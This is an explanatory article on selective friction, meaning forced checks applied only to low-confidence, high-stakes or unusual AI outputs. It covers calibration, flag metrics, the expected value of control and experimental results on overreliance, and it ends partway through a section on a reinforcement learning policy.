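# Selective friction: asking for human effort only where review pays off

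## What selective friction is

Selective friction is a way of designing AI tools so that people have to stop and think on some cases and can move quickly through the rest. For example, an AI system in an insurance office might read incoming claims and propose a category for each one. On most claims, the handler sees the proposal next to an "Accept" button and files the claim with one click, which takes about two seconds. When the system's confidence in its proposal falls below a set level, the tool hides the proposal and disables the button until the handler has chosen a category without help, which may take a minute.

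The extra question is an example of friction, a deliberate design step that adds time or effort before a person can see, accept or act on AI output. Interface designers long assumed that they should remove every delay and interruption. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the opposing view, that small obstacles, or "microboundaries", break up automatic behaviour and give people a moment to reflect. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots. It proposes "selective frictions" as a middle course between free access to a model's answer and no access, so that the answer remains available but takes some effort to get.

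Designers add friction mainly to reduce overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a state of mind. A programmer in a hurry who pastes in AI-written code with a security hole has overrelied on the tool even if she distrusts it. The opposite failure, underreliance, is ignoring AI advice that would have helped. Friction that reduces overreliance can cause underreliance, so a design that makes users reject more AI answers does not necessarily improve their decisions.

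Ibrahim and colleagues point to limited time and mental capacity for checking as reasons people accept wrong answers they could have caught. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, add that people seldom weigh each suggestion on its merits. They rely instead on a general impression of how good the system is, which an explanation attached to the answer may only strengthen.

Cognitive forcing is friction that requires thinking. The practice comes from medicine and aviation, where it took the form of checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and a rule that doctors name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026). Buçinca and colleagues adapted it to AI advice in three ways. Users had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, or click a button to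 request it. Waiting is a borderline case because it gives users time to think but doesn't require them to.

All three designs used blanket friction, which adds the same step to every case. They reduced overreliance, but participants tended to like the most effective designs least. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggested reserving the strongest forcing for the small fraction of cases where it should substantially improve the final decision. This is selective, or targeted, friction, and it requires a rule for choosing the cases.

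### What can trigger it

The most common trigger is low AI confidence. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender whose model estimates the probability *p* that an applicant is a low credit risk. The paper measures the model's uncertainty with Shannon entropy, *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%. The lender picks an entropy threshold, and any application at or above it triggers an intervention. A threshold of 0.9, for instance, would catch every applicant whose probability lay between about 32% and 68%.

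Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, advise against getting the confidence figure by asking a chatbot how sure it is, because chatbots usually report high certainty whether or not the answer is right. They prefer signals such as the quality of the retrieved documents or whether the sources agree.

High stakes are a separate reason to ask for review, especially when an action is hard to undo. This matters most for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In the web-browsing system that *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes, developers label each type of action in advance. Uploading a file is labeled as always irreversible, so the system asks the user to approve it. Scrolling a page is labeled as never irreversible, so it goes ahead at once. Clicking a button might be either, so a second language model judges whether that particular click needs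 approval. Consumer products follow similar rules. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase among the actions that may need additional review. The decision to ask need not depend on the AI's confidence. Even if an agent is right about 99 purchases in 100, a confirmation step can be worth having to catch the one it gets wrong.

A third kind of rule flags unusual inputs, meaning those unlike the model's training data. A model can be confident but badly wrong about such inputs, so a confidence threshold may miss them. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DiSorbo and colleagues (2025) studied people who could adjust an AI's numerical predictions. Ideally, people would have made large adjustments on unusual cases and small ones on ordinary cases, but their adjustments were about the same size on both. Warnings on unusual cases reduced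 the distance between people's predictions and the best possible ones by 35% on average. Endorsements on ordinary cases reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. Telling people which predictions needed little adjustment seems to have helped in itself, at least when the signal was accurate.

The trigger can also depend on the user. Collins and colleagues gave participants a short quiz, then required an extra click to see the AI's answer on topics where the participant had outscored the model. This approach requires measuring each user's ability as well as the model's, and a short quiz gives only a rough estimate of the user's.

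Designers can combine these rules. In a short position paper, *When Direct Manipulation Becomes a Guess*, Mishra (2026) proposes scaling friction according to how uncertain the AI is, how much is at stake and how easily the user can undo the result, but does not test a design. Karnatak and colleagues also want friction to increase in proportion to the risk of relying on an output. Most of the systems above use an on-off rule instead, which is simpler to build and evaluate.

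### Four things to do with a doubtful case

Once a rule has picked out a case, the mildest response is to flag it with some signal that it needs more scrutiny. The AI's answer still appears as usual, and the user is free to ignore the flag. Sargeant and colleagues use the term "selective friction" for a yellow flag next to an uncertain prediction, although a flag alone imposes no extra step.

A system can also slow the user down with a wait, a second click or a question like the one in the insurance office. This is friction in the strict sense, because getting past it always takes some time.

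Or it can withhold the AI's answer and leave the person to decide alone. Researchers call this selective prediction, or selective abstention. It makes sense only if people do better on uncertain cases without the AI than with it, and Sargeant and colleagues think this assumption often fails.

Finally, it can use selective automation, handing the whole decision to a person in doubtful cases while the AI settles the confident ones by itself. In a doubtful case, this may look just like withholding the prediction, because a person decides either way. But under selective prediction a person also sees and signs off the AI's confident answers, which nobody looks at under selective automation. The person who is handed a case can still be shown the AI's prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested selective automation both with and without showing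 the AI's assessment.

### Calibration, and how good a flag is

A confidence trigger works only if the model's stated confidence indicates how likely it is to be right. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the cases it gives 80% confidence turn out to be correct. Agarwal and colleagues write this condition as Pr(*ω* = 1 | *θ*) = *θ*, where *θ* is the AI's stated probability that a claim is true and *ω* equals 1 if the claim is true.

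A model can be accurate but badly calibrated, for example if it is right 90% of the time but reports 99% confidence on everything. Sargeant and colleagues warn that a model can also be well calibrated across a population but poorly calibrated for one demographic group, so the rule may flag that group too often or too rarely. Poor calibration can mislead even careful users because, as Karnatak and colleagues point out, prompting them to look harder at a misleading score may only reinforce the mistake.

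Besides being well calibrated, confidence scores have to vary between cases, with errors concentrated among the low scores. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every case and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a designer can't use its scores to choose which cases people should review.

Two figures measure how well flags find errors. Flag sensitivity is the share of all AI errors that are flagged, and flag precision is the share of flagged cases that contain an error. Suppose the insurance system handles 1,000 claims and is perfectly calibrated. It reports 95% confidence on 800 claims and 70% on the other 200, and the office flags everything below 80%.

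| | AI wrong | AI right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Flag sensitivity is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Flag precision is 60 out of 200, or 30%, so a handler who stops at every flag will find nothing wrong seven times in ten. The other 40 mistakes are unflagged, even though the model's confidence figures are exactly right, because 5% of the 800 unflagged claims is 40. Raising the threshold would catch them but also produce more false alarms. If the office used blanket friction, flagging all 1,000 claims, sensitivity would reach 100% and precision would fall to 10%.

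These figures are useful for judging a flag meant to find errors, but less so for one triggered by high stakes. A stakes trigger may be worth keeping at 1% precision if the one error in a hundred flags is ruinous. Both kinds of trigger can be judged by whether the expected benefit justifies the mental effort, a tradeoff psychologists study as the expected value of control.

### The dispute

The case for selective friction is that human attention is scarce. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) examines how to divide a fixed amount of human checking among many tasks when nobody knows at the outset how reliable the AI is on each one. Spreading the effort evenly has drawbacks. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) notes that constraints meant to give people room to think can also cause needless delay. For AI agents, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026)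 describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face too many prompts click "approve" by reflex. Once that happens, adding friction to every task takes up time without protecting anyone.

Critics reply that flags miss errors, and that people learn to relax when they see no flag. The table shows how much this could matter. Suppose a handler working without flags catches 30% of the errors in any group of claims, for a total of 30. Flags raise her catch rate on the flagged claims to 50%, which is also 30 errors. If she stays as alert as before on the rest, she catches another 12 there, and the total rises to 42. If her catch rate on unflagged claims drops to 10%, the total is 34. If she stops checking them altogether, the total is 30, the same as without flags. The rates are invented, but relaxation of some kind does occur. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky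 found that participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, although this made their own judgement only slightly less precise. A change in behaviour on cases without friction is a spillover, and a study that reports only on the flagged cases cannot detect it.

Even in the worst of those outcomes, the handler has read 200 claims instead of 1,000 and caught just as many errors. A third camp concludes that people should stop doing routine review altogether. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best policy in their experiment was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones, and that showing people the AI's prediction on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. Similarly, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists did not improve on average when given AI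 predictions, because they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. They did improve when they received contextual information that the AI lacked, which is a reason to keep people involved wherever they have information the model lacks.

Selective automation also leaves no one to notice the 40 unflagged errors in the table, which is tolerable if they are misfiled claims but much harder to accept if they are missed cancers. Some institutions cannot adopt it, however accurate it is. Sargeant and colleagues point out that UK law restricts solely automated decisions and treats meaningful human involvement as a main safeguard, though they doubt that human reviewers always provide the protection the law expects.

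## When a careful check is worth its effort

People reading an AI's answer decide, usually without noticing, how carefully to check it. Psychologists model such decisions with the expected value of control (EVC), which is the benefit a person can expect from a given amount of mental effort minus the burden of that effort. "Control" means the capacity to pursue a goal despite habit or distraction. Looking for a mistake in a plausible answer takes much more control than accepting it.

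### The expected value of control

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, wrote the idea as a formula:

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

The signal is the effort a person might make, defined by what they concentrate on and how intensely. The state is the person's situation, including outside conditions, such as the task's difficulty, and inner ones, such as tiredness. Pr is the probability of each possible outcome given the signal and the state, and Σ sums over all the outcomes. The value of an outcome is its immediate reward or loss plus the discounted value of whatever the person can go on to achieve from there. The cost rises with the intensity of the effort and applies whether or not the effort succeeds. According to the theory, people pick the signal with the highest EVC, so they try just hard enough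 to do the job.

Suppose the handler in the insurance office is looking at a claim for which the AI's proposed category has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a missed mistake takes an hour to repair. She can glance at the claim for 10 seconds, which catches 30% of mistakes, or study it for two minutes, which catches 70%. If we measure effort by time, a glance leaves an expected repair time of 0.4 × 0.7 × 60 = 16.8 minutes, or about 17 including the glance. A careful check leaves 0.4 × 0.3 × 60 = 7.2 minutes, or 9.2 including the check, so she should study the claim. If the proposal had only a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the totals would be about 1.2 minutes for the glance and 2.5 for the careful check, so she should only glance.

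A careful check is probably more of a burden than the time it takes would suggest. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* describes experiments in which people preferred the less demanding of two tasks even when both took equally long and were equally prone to error. In another study, people put up with physical pain to avoid mental effort.

*Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* (Frömer, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tests the theory most directly. Participants did the Stroop task, naming the ink color of a color word such as GREEN printed in red. Before each trial in the first two experiments, a cue showed whether they could earn $0.10 or $1.00, and whether payment would depend on their performance or on a weighted coin flip. People responded faster when the reward was higher and when performance counted, without becoming less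 accurate. A third experiment, with four levels of each incentive, gave the same pattern. In two of the three, the reward also had a significantly larger effect when performance counted more. The samples were small (21, 44 and 35 people), and the gains in the first two experiments were about 5 to 15 milliseconds on responses that took roughly 650. Contrary to prediction, people's pupils widened less when performance counted.

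The finding about performance matters for AI tools because telling a handler that mistakes have serious consequences may achieve little if she believes she couldn't spot one however hard she looked.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) took the same cost-benefit view of people working with an AI. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Raising the bonus from $0.01 to $0.50 per correct maze reduced overreliance, and so did making mistakes easier to see. When the display highlighted the AI's proposed path in blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Making a check easier can therefore partly replace friction where a tool can show its mistakes that plainly.

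Much of the criticism concerns the claim by Shenhav and colleagues that one brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, does the calculation. Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, report that researchers still disagree about what the region does, since it is also active when people track surprising events. One experiment found that models of learning fit the region's activity better than a model of control, but *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* disputes this result. *When do we experience effort?* raises a philosophical objection, rejecting the idea that the feeling of effort signals costs.

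A designer doesn't need to settle those arguments, because a design depends only on the claim that people check more when checking is more useful or takes less effort. The difficulty for designers is that nobody can directly observe how burdensome a check feels or how likely a user thinks an error is. The theory is therefore better at predicting whether a change will increase or decrease checking than whether a given person will check a given answer.

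### Who does the calculation

Users decide whether to check an AI's output based on the payoff they expect from checking, which can differ a lot from the actual payoff. A handler who has seen fifty correct proposals in a row may think errors are rarer than they are, and if another department repairs the mistakes, she may care little about an hour of that department's time. The designer can measure the actual payoff by auditing a sample of outputs to see how often the AI is wrong, how many mistakes people catch, and how much harm the missed ones do.

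Even a user with perfect information can rationally accept worse answers than she could produce. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model someone who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. A correct answer earns a reward *γ*, a wrong one costs a penalty *β*, and solving costs an effort *λ*. She does best by accepting whenever

*P*(AI right) ≥ *P*(she is right) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*)

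Suppose a correct answer earns 6 points, a wrong one loses 4, and working out the answer takes effort equivalent to 1 point. That effort is a tenth of the 10-point difference between a right and a wrong answer, so a person who would be right 80% of the time should accept the AI's answer whenever it is at least 70% likely to be right. The gap between the two percentages shrinks as the stakes grow, and disappears only if working out the answer takes no effort.

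Better AI makes the problem worse. In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves, so a better algorithm can lead to worse results from the person and the AI together. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that if an employer pays risk-neutral workers a fixed amount per correct answer, the pay needed to keep them checking grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% raises that minimum tenfold. Under more elaborate schemes based on accuracy, the necessary pay still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

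Yin and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the AI's outputs and paying workers a bonus for catching them. A worker's effort then depends on the bonus and on how many errors the employer plants, however good the AI becomes. The method makes checking seem more worthwhile in every case, but it also takes up workers' time with mistakes the AI never made. It works best if the planted errors look like real ones.

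Flags make checking seem more worthwhile only in the cases they mark. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time overall but 40% of the time on flagged cases, a user who knows this has four times as much reason to check a flagged case as an average one. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports a similar conclusion from Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, that oversight costs less when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail.

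A forced step stops users from skipping the check, even if they think it isn't worth the effort. But the tool can enforce only what it can observe, such as a delay, a click or a typed answer. A handler who sees no point in the check can wait out the two minutes while thinking about something else.

An experiment by Holstein and colleagues shows both the appeal of changing the perceived payoff and the ways people get around it. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Each person saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or classify the image alone. One group earned 6 pence per correct image. A second earned 3 pence per correct image, plus a 3-pence bonus for any they got right alone. A third also earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus that applied only to images where the AI's confidence was low.

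| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus on low-confidence images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The blanket bonus made accuracy slightly worse, while the targeted bonus made it slightly better. The targeted gain was larger on images where people tend to outperform the AI, with accuracy rising from 49.9% to 57.3%. On images without a bonus, the targeted group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group offered no bonus at all (79.6% against 78.6%), so there was no sign that people neglected the unrewarded images.

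The targeted group also worked more slowly. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 15 correct images per person, against 16 with no bonus. Many people also took the bonus without thinking an image through, by choosing to solve it and then entering the AI's answer. The rate of answers matching the AI's was 45% under the blanket bonus, 32% under the targeted bonus and 17% with no bonus. Some of the matches with no bonus must have been honest agreement.

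A designer can decide in advance how users should respond to a probability, instead of leaving them to work it out. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that developers should normally train a model to give calibrated probabilities and account for the relative harm of different mistakes afterwards. But if people find probabilities tiring to use, building those harms into the tool can serve them better, even though they get less information. A flag that appears when a calibrated score crosses a threshold based on those harms can offer some of both, because the model's probabilities stay calibrated and the user sees a simple signal.

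### The threshold rule

The designer's threshold follows from the comparison the handler made. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *h* the share of errors a careful check catches, *g* the share a glance catches, and *L* the loss from a missed error. A glance leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *g*)*L*, and a careful check leaves *p*(1 − *h*)*L* but costs an extra effort *c*. The careful check is worth demanding when the loss it prevents is greater than the effort:

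*p* × (*h* − *g*) × *L* > *c*

The rule uses *h* − *g* rather than *h* alone because the benefit of a careful check comes only from catching mistakes that a glance would miss. If the extra two minutes reveal nothing new, *h* equals *g* and the careful check isn't worth doing, however high the stakes.

The expected benefit of a check depends on the probability of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do, so either low confidence or high stakes can be a sensible trigger. Suppose the earlier agent, which gets one purchase in 100 wrong, asks for a 10-second confirmation that catches 80% of the mistakes that would otherwise all go through. The confirmation is worthwhile if avoiding a wrong purchase is worth more than 10 / (0.01 × 0.8) = 1,250 seconds, or about 21 minutes, of the user's time. Most people would think avoiding a wrongly booked flight is worth more than that, and a wrongly ordered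 box of pens less.

Invented figures can illustrate how whole policies compare. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors, and the system flags 200 outputs that contain 80 of those errors. Flag sensitivity is then 80% and flag precision is 40%. As in the handler example, a careful check takes two minutes and catches 70% of errors, while a glance takes 10 seconds and catches 30%. With no friction, people glance at every output. With blanket friction, they check every output carefully. With targeted friction, they check the flagged outputs carefully and glance at the rest.

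| Policy | Errors caught | Hours spent |
|---|---|---|
| No friction | 30 | 2.8 |
| Targeted friction | 56 + 6 = 62 | 8.9 |
| Blanket friction | 70 | 33.3 |

Targeted friction catches 32 more errors than no friction and takes 6.1 more hours of work, or about 11 minutes per additional error. Blanket friction catches another eight errors but takes another 24.4 hours, or about three hours per error. Targeted friction is therefore the best policy when catching an error is worth between about 11 minutes and three hours of work. Below that range, it's better to let people glance at every output, and above it, to have them check every output carefully.

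The threshold rule gives the same limits. The extra effort *c* is 110 seconds, or 1.83 minutes. On flagged outputs *p* is 0.4, so the loss must exceed 1.83 / (0.4 × 0.4), or about 11 minutes. On unflagged outputs *p* is 20/800 = 0.025, so the loss must exceed 1.83 / (0.025 × 0.4), or about 183 minutes.

An office that compared only blanket friction with no friction would get a misleading answer. Blanket friction catches 40 more errors and takes 30.6 more hours, an average of 46 minutes per error. If each missed error wastes an hour, the extra checking saves time overall. However, 24 of those extra hours go to finding the last eight errors, at three hours each, which is three times what catching them saves.

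The rule also leaves out underreliance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who takes AI advice, in which rejecting good advice can lead to a wrong answer, just as accepting bad advice can. Suppose a careful check spoils one correct output in 100 and a glance spoils none. Among the 800 unflagged outputs, careful checking would then catch eight more errors and create 7.8 new ones. If a new error is as harmful as a missed one, there is almost no benefit to justify the extra 24 hours, however high the stakes. Among the 200 flagged outputs, careful checking would catch 32 more errors and create 1.2.

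### When people relax on unflagged cases

The discussion so far assumes that people keep glancing at unflagged outputs as they did before the tool had flags. The theory gives a reason to doubt this. A user who learns that unflagged outputs are wrong only 2.5% of the time, rather than 10%, has a quarter as much reason to look at them. Checking them less is then a response to accurate information and needn't be careless.

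Let *g*′ be the share of errors people catch in unflagged cases once flags exist, and *s* the flag sensitivity. Targeted friction catches *s* × *h* of all errors among the flagged cases and (1 − *s*) × *g*′ among the rest. It catches more errors than no friction only if

*s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *g*′ > *g*

With the catch rates above and a flag that finds only 30% of errors, *g*′ has to stay above about 13% for targeted friction to catch more errors than review without flags. If it falls to 5%, people catch fewer than 25 errors in 100, compared with 30 without flags. With a sensitivity of 80%, people catch 56 errors in the flagged cases alone, so targeted friction does better even if they ignore everything else. This is true whenever the sensitivity is above *g*/*h*, here 43%. In the earlier insurance example, the sensitivity was exactly *g*/*h* (0.3/0.5, or 60%), so a handler who relaxed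 completely did no better than without flags.

If people relax and skip all 800 unflagged outputs in the larger example, they miss six more errors but save 2.2 hours, or 22 minutes per error. An office that loses less than 22 minutes to each missed error benefits from the skipping. For an office that loses more, the skipping strengthens the case for blanket friction, which now catches 14 more errors than targeted friction instead of eight. Blanket friction then becomes worthwhile once the office loses 1.9 hours to each missed error, instead of three.

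How far *g*′ falls has to be measured. The fact-checkers who put in less effort when the AI was confident became only slightly less precise. Studies of warnings on headlines have looked for the same effect in what people believe about unmarked items. Withholding doubtful answers may have a similar effect. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that an AI that sometimes declined to answer reduced the mental burden on users who considered themselves financial experts by about 20%. The paper estimates that the lighter burden made these users about 2.3 percentage points more likely to accept advice. This small increase is harmful only to the extent that the advice was wrong.

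Approval fatigue makes blanket friction less effective. The comparison assumed that a careful check catches 70% of errors every time, including the thousandth. If fatigue lowers that rate to 65% under blanket friction, blanket friction catches only three more errors than targeted friction for the same 24 extra hours, or about eight hours per error. Below 62%, it catches fewer errors than targeted friction and still takes almost four times as long. If people click through until each check is no better than a glance, blanket friction catches the same 30 errors as no friction.

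Relaxation and fatigue can occur together. Blanket friction catches more errors than targeted friction whenever its catch rate with tired checkers is above *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *g*′. In the example, that threshold lies between 56%, if people ignore unflagged outputs, and 62%, if they stay as alert as before. With a flag that finds only 30% of errors, it lies between 21% and 42%, so even badly tired checkers would catch more under blanket friction. The choice therefore depends heavily on how good the flag is, which a designer can measure before changing the interface.

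### Accurate advice that stops people looking

Correct AI advice can also make a decision worse, because people who have been told part of the answer may stop looking for the rest. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) analyze a decision-maker who receives advice and then chooses how much more information to gather before acting. She is fully rational and knows exactly how reliable the advice is. Gathering information takes effort in proportion to how much uncertainty it removes. Chen and colleagues distinguish the quality of her final decision from her net payoff, which is that quality minus her effort.

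They work through the case of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. There is a 10% chance that the patient is severely ill, a 30% chance that the patient is at low risk, and a 60% chance that the patient has a condition that makes treatment harmful. Treatment is worth 3 to a severely ill patient, 1 to a low-risk patient and −3 to a patient it harms. Withholding it is worth 0.

Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding. Her decisions are worth 0.364 on average, and subtracting 0.244 for her effort leaves a net value of 0.120. With an AI that identifies every severe case without error, she treats those cases at once. The remaining patients have a one-in-three chance of benefiting a little from treatment and a two-in-three chance of being harmed. Further tests no longer seem worth the effort, so she treats none of them. Her decisions are now worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300, and she spends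 no effort.

Decision quality has fallen by 17.6%, while the doctor's net payoff has more than doubled. Decisions got worse because an investigation that used to find some of the low-risk patients who would benefit no longer happens. The AI made no mistakes, so this isn't overreliance, and an audit that compared the AI's reports with the truth would find nothing wrong.

In the theory, advice never lowers the average quality of a decision when there are only two possible states of the world, such as "this claim is valid" and "this claim is not". Advice may still reduce how much people investigate, but it can't settle one question and so end the search for the answer to another, as it can with three or more states. This guarantee assumes the user reads the advice correctly, so it doesn't cover someone who overestimates the AI's reliability.

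Advice can also draw attention away from high-stakes distinctions. In another example, a decision-maker sorts cases into three high-stakes categories and one routine category. The advice sometimes makes the routine category look likelier, and the decision-maker then spends less effort telling the high-stakes ones apart. The loss is small, about 0.6% of decision quality, and it can't occur in this kind of sorting task if every category matters equally. More informative advice doesn't reliably prevent harm, because decision quality can fall before it rises as the advice improves.

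Chen and colleagues recommend checking whether confidence flags and summaries lead people to skip follow-up tests, record reviews or verification that would have mattered. A missing flag means only that the AI is confident about the one thing it assessed. If users take it to mean that nothing about the case needs attention, it can have the same effect as the AI's "not severe" judgment.

A forced step could bring the investigation back, but the doctor would have to put in more effort. In the treatment example, finding out everything about the patients without severe illness would raise decision quality from 0.300 to 0.600, but it would require about 0.57 in effort. A partial investigation would also require more effort than it was worth to her, or she would have chosen it herself. Forcing her to investigate makes sense only if the hospital gives the patients' outcomes more weight than she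 does.

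## Thinking first, on every case or on chosen ones

Experiments can test whether making people think helps them catch more of an AI's errors. One early experiment made participants stop and think on every case.

### A forced step before every answer

Buçinca and colleagues tested their three designs (answering first, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking to see the AI's suggestion) online with 199 participants. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested swaps and gave figures for the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavor. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in it.

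Each person used two of the designs. For comparison, some people worked without AI for part of the time, and some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | n/a | 64% | 48% |
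| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did far better without AI on the meals the AI got wrong. Over all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. The averages suggest that it lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the meals the AI got right. Those meals were three times as common as the ones it got wrong, so this loss would have cancelled most of the gain on the rest.

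If the forced step had appeared only when the AI was wrong, and people had otherwise behaved as they did without it, accuracy would have been about 61%. No real flag can identify the AI's errors that well, but the estimate roughly indicates how much accuracy blanket forcing can lose on cases that need no extra thought.

One comparison design flagged the AI's uncertainty by stating its confidence only when it was uncertain. This design did not do significantly better than the explanation alone. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether people need to commit to an answer first or just need time.

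The evidence that users dislike forcing is weaker than the evidence that it reduces overreliance. On average, people trusted the AI slightly less under the forcing designs (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. Buçinca and colleagues base the trade-off they report on correlations, in which people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. The forced step may have annoyed them, or they may have liked the system less because they had noticed its mistakes.

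Forcing may also do less for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Four survey questions measured this stable personality trait, called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% correct for people high in the trait, and from 9% to 26% for people low in it). But only people high in the trait got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing a replacement. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while the other group's rose from 3% to 6%.

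### Questions about an AI's plan

Before drafting a document, an AI assistant may list its planned steps for the user to check. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing people to question such plans helped them find mistakes. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and reorganizing the minutes of a council meeting. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts, and three of the plans contained a planted error. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

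One of four groups had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed in proposing it. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question, a significant difference, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of question matters than that questioning a plan reduces overreliance.

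Even the comparison between the two questions is unreliable. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high in the assumptions group as in the control group. The adjusted model ranks the four conditions in the opposite order to the raw figures. It also reverses the raw finding that people were less accurate on tasks with errors. The model may have been predicting inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback, but that is a guess.

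The forced questions did not significantly increase people's overall mental workload. People found the assumptions question less demanding alone than combined with the what-if question. They still rated the combination as the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance, so users' opinions may be a poor guide to which question works.

In separate interviews, 12 people thought aloud while trying both questions. The questions led people who had skipped the plan to read it, and often made them go back to the source material. Half of the interviewees preferred the assumptions question. Some found the what-if question tiring, and one said it interrupted their thinking.

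### A policy that learns when to help

Both of those experiments gave a person the same kind of friction on every case within a condition. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried varying the friction by person and by case. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. The offline version learns from a fixed record of earlier sessions, so it doesn't have to experiment on new users.

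Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an inactive 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. One set was better because of a single factor, which could be intensity, the person's goal, safety or a medical condition.

To build the record, the researchers had 142 people answer 33 questions each. On 24 of those questions, the tool offered one of four kinds of support, chosen largely at random:

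- no help from the AI
- an explanation without a recommendation, such as a remark that pilates supports flexibility
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation on request

The AI's recommendations were right 75% of the time. The four kinds of support are the actions the program can choose from. It makes the choice by looking at the current state, which consists of five facts:

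- whether the person is high or low in need for cognition
- which of the four factors decides the question
- whether the AI's recommendation is right
- how well the person has done on earlier questions about that factor (split at 60% correct)
- how well the person did on three opening questions without help (split at 50% correct)

The deciding factor has four possible values and each of the four other facts has two, so there are 4 × 2⁴ = 64 possible states.

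The program also needs a reward to aim for. The researchers combined success on the current question with success on a later test question about the same factor, which the person answered without AI:

reward = (1 − *w*) × (correct now) + *w* × (correct later)

Each term in brackets is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Setting *w* to 0 rewards only immediate accuracy, while setting it to 1 rewards only learning.

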